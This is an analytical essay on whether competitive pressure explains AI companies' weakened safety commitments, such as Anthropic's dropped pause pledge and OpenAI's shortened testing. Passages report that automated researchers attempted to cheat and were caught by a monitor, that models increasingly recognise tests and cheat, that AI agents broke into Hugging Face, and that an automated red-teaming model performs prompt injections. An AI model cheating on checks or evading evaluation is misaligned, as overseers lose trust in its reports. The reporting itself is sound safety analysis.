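Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is the best public case for this method, because several people involved have explained it. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

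In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. On this account, Anthropic was responding to competition it expected, not to any one launch.

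**The announcement.** In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, with biological risk as the main example.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company would find the requirements for the most capable models very hard to meet alone.

Anthropic mentioned no rival in these reasons, and the last is partly technical. It cited RAND's judgment that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A company with no competitors would face the same obstacle. Anthropic also wrote that it had met the policy's existing safeguard requirements, known as ASL-3, at reasonable cost; it was concerned about the stricter levels still to come.

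Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told a journalist that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, gives a different emphasis in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He says the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models from state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

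He also says that under the old pledge, staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He does not think this pressure led them to make unreasonable decisions. Such pressure is awkward for an employee to admit, so his account of it is better evidence than his praise for the new policy.

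When Anthropic released the new version, it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. An outsider could reasonably suspect that the company was trying to look less restrictive for political reasons.

### Which explanations survive

The policy and Karnofsky's post seem to conflict. Anthropic officially attributes the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem at all. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In a footnote, he says both accounts are honest and people explain the change differently because they had different ideas of what the original policy was for.

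The disagreement over whether "design flaws" or "competition" explains the change matters less when asking what Anthropic would have done without rivals. Karnofsky's main objection to a long pause is that other companies would carry on, and he allows that a pause might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to behave similarly. The two explanations overlap because the pledge was badly designed partly because Anthropic had competitors.

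Some of the flaws would have existed anyway. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by skilled insiders, and Karnofsky worries that the focus on model weights took effort away from more ordinary security work. A highly critical commenter on his post supports this part of his account, saying they had long told Anthropic employees that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that the company would have to change its commitments. A critic has little reason to invent an excuse for Anthropic, though the commenter was recalling these warnings after the event.

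Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, long before the Pentagon dispute became public, so the dispute is unlikely to have started the revision. It could still have influenced the release date or the final wording. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main responsibility, which explains when he started more simply than a rival's launch does. DeepSeek had released R1 a few weeks before he began, and that timing could mislead someone looking for a rival's launch that prompted the change.

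| Explanation | Strongest support | Main difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected competition | The policy, Kaplan's remark and Karnofsky's opposition to slowing down alone | No record shows what Anthropic would have promised without rivals | Survives as a contributing cause |
| Design flaws | A year of drafting, and support from a hostile critic | The largest flaw was partly the cost of pausing while rivals continued | Survives, but overlaps with competition |
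| Weak regulation | The announcement | Karnofsky calls this old news, so it explains the timing poorly | Survives as a background cause |
| The Pentagon dispute | It coincided with the release | The revision was already under way | Fails as the origin, but may have affected timing or wording |
| One rival's launch | R1 came just before Karnofsky's first proposals | None of the accounts mentions it, and his new job explains the date | Weak |

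Competition very probably contributed to the removal of the pause pledge, but the evidence does not show how much. Karnofsky's first proposal and the dated drafts that followed would help show this. A draft that already lacked the pledge, and whose notes discussed only unworkable security goals, would support the design explanation. Margin notes about how many months the company would lose to OpenAI or Google by pausing would be evidence for competitive pressure.

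### Clauses that tie safeguards to rivals' conduct

A competitor-contingent clause in a safety framework lets requirements change according to what rivals do. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to rivals' models when judging their own risks. The table shows the positions of four of them in October 2025.

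| Company | Trigger | What the company may do | Duty to disclose in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise and they remain more protective than the rival's | Acknowledge the change publicly and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
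| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which poses a serious risk for the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the U.S. government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | For example, its model is no more capable in any meaningful way than public models with weaker security | Adjust its recommended security level | None |
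| Meta | The catastrophe in question could happen without Meta's model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold | None |

Meta's rule, unlike the others, is part of the definition of danger. Meta counts a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. A rival's release could therefore move a Meta model below the threshold without Meta deciding to relax a safeguard. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

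OpenAI and Anthropic justify their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may also fear a competitive disadvantage, although none of the frameworks gives this as a reason. Even a documented use of a clause would therefore not by itself show a response to competitive pressure, since the company might have relaxed the safeguard because it had become pointless rather than because it was slowing the company down. As with R1, the best clue would be whether the company relaxed only the safeguards that the rival's model had made pointless.

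The history of these clauses also makes it harder to attribute them to one competitive shock. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that cautious developers write some flexibility into their policies in case others rushed ahead, in a passage quoted by Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea. Anthropic's first policy, published that year, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governmental authorities. Its October 2024 version introduced the broader clause. Google DeepMind and Meta followed in February 2025, and OpenAI in April.

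OpenAI added its clause about three months after R1, but Anthropic had adopted a similar one three months before R1, so OpenAI may simply have borrowed the idea. In September 2025, when competition was hardly weaker, Google DeepMind removed one of its references to rivals but kept others.

### Anthropic's new commitments about competitors

Version 3.0 replaced Anthropic's old clause with three commitments, set out in an appendix, that work in the opposite direction. The first two depend on "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

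- **If Anthropic is in the lead:** when it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If competitors are careful:** when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
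- **If one competitor finds a better safeguard:** when Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the improvement, but will not necessarily delay.

The old clause allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was careless, while the new ones can raise them if a rival is careful. But the duty to delay does not apply in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. The first commitment resembles the Armstrong model with public information, in which the leader's safety level falls as its lead shrinks.

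Karnofsky describes these commitments as signaling intentions, and thinks both their benefits and their downsides are fairly small. Anthropic often cannot know what safeguards a competitor uses or how capable its unreleased models are. He did not want a rule that could force a very costly pause merely because Anthropic lacked evidence about a competitor.

Another part of version 3.0 could produce better evidence. It applies if Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' systems pose risks anyway. Anthropic must then discuss this argument in its regular Risk Reports, compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve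 the report. The reports would provide a dated record of how Anthropic's leaders weighed their rivals' conduct, although Anthropic may redact parts of the public version.

### Whether any company has invoked a clause

None of the four companies appears to have publicly invoked its clause by December 2026. This silence is stronger evidence that a company hasn't used its clause if the company has a duty to disclose its use. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that OpenAI has used its clause, and thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI would follow its own disclosure rule if it had. With no disclosure, the probability falls to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. Google DeepMind's clause doesn't require an announcement, so outsiders might have only a 10% chance of hearing about its use. Starting from the same 50%, the probability falls only to 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%.

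OpenAI may also be unlikely to invoke its clause formally, however strong the pressure. To meet the clause's standard of rigorous confirmation, it would have to establish how capable a rival's model is and whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues note that companies have trouble judging even their own models, and that rivals may keep their safeguards confidential. A company under pressure could find it easier to rewrite its framework, or to decide that a model falls just below a threshold.

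Anthropic rewrote its policy rather than waiting until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky considered whether it should have waited, but he thought the world would probably ignore an announcement that Anthropic was invoking the clause, and that other developers would learn to drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. A study that counted only formal uses of clauses would therefore miss the most important change to Anthropic's policy.

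In November 2026, Anthropic moved closer to the conditions in its new appendix. By then it had linked "highly capable" to its threshold for automated AI research, and its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists an updated version of that threshold. One way to meet it is for AI to contribute substantially to doubling the normal pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had met the threshold in a November 10 filing for its planned share sale. Anthropic based that decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain.

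The commitment to delay also depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That condition probably did not hold, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of crossing the threshold.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down anyway. Reports differ on what it stopped. Mathur describes a delay in training the next model, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A delay in training need not delay the release of a finished model, so an analyst would have to establish what Anthropic stopped before measuring the delay.

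Amodei presented the decision as a voluntary move to a higher standard and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic had already clarified, in a revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* soon after version 3.0, that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. By July, the policy included a promise to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its commitments about competitors did not cover.

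A clause about rivals shows that a company planned for a certain response to them, but it is weak evidence of how the company will behave. Anthropic never announced using the clause that let it lower its safeguards, and it later slowed down when its new commitments probably did not require it to.

### Justifications that the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a large frontier developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it.

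Over several years, these justifications could form a dated series covering every large developer subject to the law. Researchers could check whether companies cite rivals more often when the race is close, and whether several companies give the same reason within weeks of each other. They could also record companies' stated reasons for the kind of changes Zhu counted.

Each justification would still be a public statement, probably reviewed by lawyers. A company can comply by giving a good argument for the change, even if it made the change for another reason. For example, a company that dropped a test to save three weeks might truthfully explain that the test had never found anything. The ban on misleading statements makes it riskier to invent a reason, but it does not require a company to rank its motives.

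The legal duty to justify changes may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls that policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. If only the compliance framework counts under the law, Anthropic could revise its better-known policy without having to justify the change. It explained version 3.0 of the policy at length anyway, but another company might not.

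The dated filings for Anthropic's share sale let outsiders date a change in its official position to within about a week. In the first filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a sharp acceleration in its research until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and on November 10 that it had met its threshold. Outsiders cannot do the same for the pause pledge, because nobody has published the drafts.

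Securities filings are also biased, because companies list every risk that investors might later sue them for omitting. Almost any technology company's filing would include a warning about competition, so finding one would hardly change a researcher's belief about a particular safety decision.

Redactions can be more informative, because a company may give its competitors as the reason for disclosing less. Anthropic withheld some of its evidence on the pace of AI research from the public, and said the redactions were meant to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Its motive is still unclear, because it might want to protect its lead, to avoid speeding up a dangerous race, or both.

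METR read the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had said the speedup was less than 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from the private figures. Both statements can be true, but they leave very different impressions. An analyst who relies on public reports should expect similar gaps between public and private accounts of competition.

### Employees, open letters and court records

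Employees can describe decisions that their companies never document. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems, so he was in a position to see how OpenAI divided its resources.

Leike's remark is good evidence that OpenAI's priorities had shifted, but weaker evidence that competition caused the shift. A company with no close rival might also favor products over safety research because products bring in money. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he may also have had an interest in how the two companies compared. To connect an account like this to competition, an interviewer would need to ask which request the company refused, who refused it, and whether anyone mentioned a rival at the time.

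The accounts that reach the public are also a biased sample. People who leave in protest have more reason to speak than people who leave satisfied, and some cannot speak freely. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns, and the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing one. Silence from former employees is therefore weaker evidence when a company restricts what they can say. Anthropic also commits to updating its board every quarter on reports that it has broken its own policy, which would include complaints from people who never resigned or spoke to a journalist.

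Open letters reduce reliance on one unhappy person because many people sign them. But a letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, is evidence of what its signatories believe about the industry. It is weak evidence of why a particular company cut a particular test, unless some of them took part in that decision. Signatories also endorse wording that others drafted, so a letter with a hundred signatures provides far fewer than a hundred independent accounts.

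Court cases can produce evidence closer to the invented memo. Witnesses testify under penalty of perjury, and each side can force the other to hand over messages it would never have published. In a May 2015 email filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that if advanced AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman wrote this privately, before OpenAI existed, so he had no safety decision to excuse.

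That email shows that rivalry with Google was among the reasons for founding OpenAI, but it cannot explain why OpenAI allowed about a week for GPT-4o's tests nine years later. Lawyers also choose exhibits to win a case, and Musk's case concerned OpenAI's structure and mission. A lawsuit over harm from a specific model would be more likely to reveal the test schedule, requests for more time and messages about rivals' launch dates.

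### Why companies overstate or understate competition

Blaming rivals can make a company look better because it presents a choice as a necessity. It also supports whatever the company wants from government, whether rules that bind everyone or freedom to move faster. The motive can even sound public-spirited. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that holds this view can describe almost any effort to stay ahead as safety work.

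Companies also have reasons to hide the influence of rivals. Customers may not want a product that its maker rushed. Williams and colleagues also warn that a company could increase its liability if it recognizes a risk, adopts a safeguard and then weakens it because a competitor did. The company could hardly argue later that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had already acknowledged the risk. In some places, it also could not avoid liability by arguing that its rivals would have caused the harm anyway. Courts there have held several asbestos companies responsible for the same worker's illness, even though precautions by any one of them alone would not have prevented it.

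Actions that involve a sacrifice are usually better evidence than words, but they have the same problem in a milder form. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. He acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. thezvi rejects the idea that these decisions were sinister schemes, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

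The direction of the bias depends partly on the audience, so researchers should record the audience for each statement and compare what the same company tells different people. OpenAI has given two accounts of how it sets release dates. After reports in 2024 that GPT-4o's tests were rushed, it said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined the dates. In January 2025, after R1 had alarmed investors, Altman promised to bring some releases forward. Either OpenAI's approach changed in between, or at least one of these accounts left something out.

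## Company growth and cheaper safety work as rival explanations

OpenAI responded to a report that it had cut its safety testing from months to days by saying that automation had made the tests more efficient. If so, a company can spend less time on testing and protect people just as well. Similarly, when a company grows by hiring mostly for other jobs, safety staff become a smaller share of its workforce, which may not reduce protection either. An analyst who blames competition for the whole decline in testing time or staffing share may therefore be wrong to assume that protection has declined.

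### When a company outgrows its safety team

A hypothetical company grows from 300 employees to 1,800 while its safety staff grow from 30 to 90, so safety staff fall from 10% of the company to 5%. A critic can say that the company has halved its commitment to safety, and the company can reply that it has tripled it.

Both are using correct numbers. The change in safety staff has two parts:

- growth at the old share: 10% × (1,800 − 300) = +150
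- fall in the share: (5% − 10%) × 1,800 = −90
- total change: +150 − 90 = +60

The company has 60 more safety staff than before, but 90 fewer than it would have if they still made up 10% of employees. Whether that shortfall matters depends on what the new employees do. A company that hires 500 people to sell an existing model doesn't need 50 more people to test it. But the work of investigating misuse grows with the number of users, which can rise faster than the number of employees.

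Analysts would naturally start with the absolute number of safety staff, but that number depends on whom they count. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, across several other teams. An analyst who counted only the people on a team called Preparedness would record a cut even if all its former members were still doing the same work.

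People who aren't on a company's payroll can also do its safety work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations whose staff will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That adds 24 person-months of work, but the amount of work doesn't show how much the assessors can find out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

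Effort per release is often more informative than team size. Suppose the invented company used to release two models a year and now releases eight.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 30 | 90 | +200% |
| Safety staff as a share of all staff | 10% | 5% | −50% |
| Releases per year | 2 | 8 | +300% |
| Safety staff per yearly release | 15 | 11.25 | −25% |

Each release now gets a quarter less effort, although the team has tripled. Effort per release would have stayed the same if the company had made six releases a year. The analyst still has to separate new models from small updates, because small updates need less testing.

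Researchers can also check whether other support functions shrank as a share of the company's staff. If legal and finance fell from 10% to 5% too, growth looks like a good explanation, since large companies can often manage with proportionally fewer support staff. If legal and finance stayed at 10%, the company treated safety differently.

This check can wrongly rule out competitive pressure, because a company in a hurry might hold back hiring in every department that neither builds nor sells. It helps to compare departments that can delay a launch, such as safety testing, security review and product legal, with those that can't, such as payroll. If the first group's share fell while payroll's did not, pressure for speed explains the change better than growth does.

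### Why adjusting for size can hide the effect of competition

A researcher comparing several companies could control for growth by adding headcount to the regression, so that each company is compared only with others of its size. This removes a bias if the companies grew for reasons unrelated to their rivals. But if competition affects safety practice partly by making companies grow, growth is a mediator, and controlling for it removes that part of competition's effect from the estimate.

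Suppose the invented company hired so quickly because a rival's launch had alarmed it. Without the launch it would have reached only 900 employees, with 8% of them, or 72 people, in safety. Suppose also that companies that reach 1,800 employees without such pressure have 6% of their staff in safety. The launch then had these effects on the share:

- total effect: 5% − 8% = −3 percentage points
- effect through growth: 6% − 8% = −2 points
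- effect by other routes: 5% − 6% = −1 point

Controlling for company size removes two-thirds of the effect of competition from the results, leaving only the last figure. The launch also left the company with 90 safety staff instead of 72. Competition therefore lowered the share of staff working on safety but raised their number, and a study has to state which of the two it is about.

The one-point figure is an answer to the narrower question of whether competition lowered the priority of safety in a company of a given size, but even that answer can be wrong. A company that reached 1,800 employees without pressure from rivals must have had some other reason to grow, perhaps an unusually popular consumer app. Such an app attracts abuse, so the company may need extra safety staff. Comparing this company with one of the same size that did face pressure would then mix the effect of competition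 with the effect of the app. Adding headcount to the regression created this problem by matching companies that had grown for different reasons.

Headcount from before the launch is safer to use, because the launch cannot have changed it. A hiring plan from that time is better still. If the plan already called for 1,800 employees, the growth was not a response to the launch, and the researcher can subtract its effect. If the plan called for 900, the other 900 hires may be part of the effect of competition, provided nothing else changed the plan. Even with hiring plans, the effect of competition would be hard to isolate after ChatGPT's launch, because the launch also revealed a much larger market.

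### How much better methods can explain

Another invented company used to spend 50 person-weeks testing a model on 100 scenarios. It now spends 15 person-weeks on 40 scenarios, so effort has fallen by 35 person-weeks, or 70%.

The testers have become faster. They used to cover two scenarios per person-week and now cover about 2.7. At the new speed, the old coverage would take:

100 × (15 ÷ 40) = 37.5 person-weeks

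The saving therefore has two parts:

- saved by learning: 50 − 37.5 = 12.5 person-weeks
- saved by covering less: 37.5 − 15 = 22.5 person-weeks

Learning explains about 36% of the saving. Competition is only one possible explanation for the other 22.5 person-weeks. For example, the company may have dropped 60 scenarios because they had never revealed a fault.

As in Gan's race model, the split depends on the order of the calculation. Dropping the 60 scenarios at the old speed would have saved 30 person-weeks, leaving only 5 to attribute to learning. The figure of 12.5 person-weeks is better for judging a claim that efficiency made a cut harmless, because it compares the old effort with the effort the same coverage would take today. It is also more favorable to the company.

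The calculation assumes that the 40 remaining scenarios are as hard as the 60 that the company dropped. If the company kept the easy ones, they might always have taken 15 person-weeks, and its staff would not have learned to do the work faster. Scenarios also differ in what they can reveal. Business Standard reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, so replacing 100 single prompts with 40 long conversations might be an improvement.

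The calculation separates saved effort from lost coverage but cannot show what caused either, because a rival's launch may also have prompted the company to buy faster tools.

### Signs that testing really became cheaper

If better methods explain the saving, the company should still test for the same range of dangers. An analyst can check this by listing the dangers and recording, for each model, whether and how the company tested for each one. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) could be a starting point. It compares the evaluations that developers and outsiders report, including 248 sources published after models came out, and breaks the results down by type of impact and release date. Like system cards, it is limited to published evaluations.

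Faults found after release should not rise either. The analyst needs to adjust for the number of users and for how hard people are looking for faults, because a popular model will produce more complaints than an obscure one of the same quality. This check works for everyday errors but is little help with rare catastrophes, which may not occur for years even if the tests were poor.

If better tools explain a drop in hours spent on safety work, the drop should also be largest where the tools improved. A program that writes attacks automatically should reduce the hours spent on red-teaming much more than the hours laboratory experts spend judging whether a model's biological advice would work. If both fell by the same share in the same month, a deadline is a more likely cause than a tool.

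Faster work may not shorten every test. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those involving memory, very long tasks or many agents working together. annawang proposes a minimum wait between filing a record of a model with an auditor and using the model inside the company, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. If this is right, fifteen testers working for one week may miss a problem that one tester would notice over fifteen weeks, even though both take 15 person-weeks.

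### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers just days to evaluate recent models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3, compares its few days of testing with six months for GPT-4, and reports that the sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Several outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), but they relied on the same eight people and so do not corroborate it.

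OpenAI pointed to automated testing. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested it was not very fair to say testing had been reduced.

OpenAI gave a fuller account four days after the story, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. It said advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated evaluations that could "keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would still do "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

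On this account, OpenAI automated its tests to fit a faster release schedule. Automation may therefore have been a way of coping with competition, which makes it a poor alternative to the competition explanation. The attribution depends on why the schedule became faster. OpenAI credited technical progress, while the newspaper's sources pointed to pressure from rivals, and both could be right.

GPT-4's six months are also a weak baseline because they included work to make the model easier to use, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reported that 50 academics and experts examined the model over six months. Their work would total about 1,300 person-weeks if all of them worked full time, but only 50 if each worked five days. That range is too wide to calculate a productivity gain from.

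GPT-4o is a closer comparison. Its tests for catastrophic risks took a week or nine days in May 2024, depending on the account, so a few days for o3 may be a small cut or none. Most of the fall from GPT-4's level may therefore have come almost a year before the story, too early for DeepSeek-R1 or any tool OpenAI built afterward to explain it. The figures may cover different sets of tests, however, so this is only a rough check.

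The best evidence against OpenAI's reply concerns which models it tested. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to bring out dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Such testing requires special datasets and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that o3-mini's safety report gave such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then pointed out that the updated framework had dropped the promise.

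Faster automated tests do not explain why OpenAI left out a test that depends on experts. Some of its saving therefore seems to have come from testing less, like the 22.5 person-weeks in the invented case. This does not show why OpenAI left the test out. OpenAI said that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. It may have judged that the test was not worth the effort.

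Other evidence favors OpenAI. It tested intermediate versions of its models, which a former technical employee called bad practice, but OpenAI said these versions were nearly identical to the final ones. If so, some of the testing may have begun before the period the sources counted. OpenAI also says it has worked with a wider range of outside evaluators since GPT-4, although having more evaluators with less time each could either increase or reduce coverage.

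o3's own results cannot settle the dispute. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach its "High" danger threshold in any of the three categories that its framework tracks. That conclusion came from the testing whose quality is in question. A later test of a fine-tuned o3 by outside experts would be better evidence, but it would require OpenAI's cooperation.

### What automation could do by 2026

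By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had much stronger evidence that some testing could be automated. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to carry out prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks on other models, and rewarded those models for resisting the attacks and finishing their tasks.

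OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios not used in training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a new type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI trained later models to resist this attack, and it now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

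For prompt injection, automation seems to have widened coverage as well as saving labor. OpenAI does not report how many hours the humans worked, so an analyst cannot calculate scenarios per person-week. Computing power also replaced some of the labor. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with computing power on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs (post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product). A count of safety staff would not include that spending.

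GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but OpenAI trained the model on attacks from GPT-Red, so the figure may not hold for an attacker with different methods. OpenAI also plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers. OpenAI dates GPT-Red's predecessors to the six months before July 2026, which is too late to justify shorter tests in April 2025.

Anthropic has automated part of the search for ways to correct the faults found when a model is tested. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best that the strong model could achieve. The copies of Claude closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But their best method brought no statistically significant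 improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

A later study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came closer to production. It had Claude work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Claude reduced all ten, mostly in small models, without a significant loss on three tests of general ability. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

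The study shows that hourly prices can exaggerate a gain in productivity. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, a ratio of almost 38. But the automated researchers worked in teams of five and needed an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, which comes to about $128. One human's eight hours cost up to $1,200, so the ratio falls to about nine, excluding the cost of the chips that trained the models. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

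Automation worked in these studies because benchmarks already existed for the faults, but Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have one. The automated researchers also need supervision, since a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work. Anthropic had already suggested in its April study that the main constraint on alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. Claims that safety work has become cheaper are therefore much more believable for faults that are easy to measure than for rare catastrophic ones.

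### Evaluators who cannot keep up

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some outside testers said they now had far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they could not run large tests before the deadline. These testers have an interest in asking for more access, and Axios does not name most of them. Still, efficiency alone does not easily explain their complaints, because if testing had become cheaper across the board, they should be finishing comfortably in the time they get.

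The tests themselves are becoming harder to build. Models now score so highly on many routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators learn little from the results. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

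Outdated tests can reverse the result of the productivity calculation. Return to the company that covers 40 scenarios in 15 person-weeks, and suppose that every new model passes 20 of them, so that only the other 20 are informative. If all 100 of the original scenarios were informative, matching them today would take:

100 × (15 ÷ 20) = 75 person-weeks

The company would now need 25 more person-weeks than it originally spent to get the same information from testing, so learning explains none of the 35 person-weeks it saved.

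Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models have also started to cheat more and to recognize when they are being tested. But he attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the fact that companies let outsiders in voluntarily and evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A company without close rivals might treat its evaluators no better, so the testers' difficulties are stronger evidence against the efficiency explanation than for the competition explanation.

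Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, long before its public release. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training instead of shortly before release. A company that made this change could improve its protection even as its pre-release testing shrank to a few days, but an analyst who measured only pre-release testing would record a cut in safety work.

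## New evidence about risk as a rival explanation

Company growth and better tools can shrink safety work even if managers think the danger is as great as before. A company may also learn that its models are less dangerous than it feared, which is a good reason to relax a safeguard and might lead it to do so even if it had no rivals. But a company that cut a test to save time could conveniently give the same explanation.

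### Four tests for a change of belief

Suppose the invented company drops its expert review of a model's biological advice. It says a new study found that such advice hardly helps beginners. An analyst can check this explanation in four ways:

1. **The evidence came before the change.** If managers dropped the review in March and first saw the study in May, the study was not the reason. What matters is when they saw the results, which may be months before publication.
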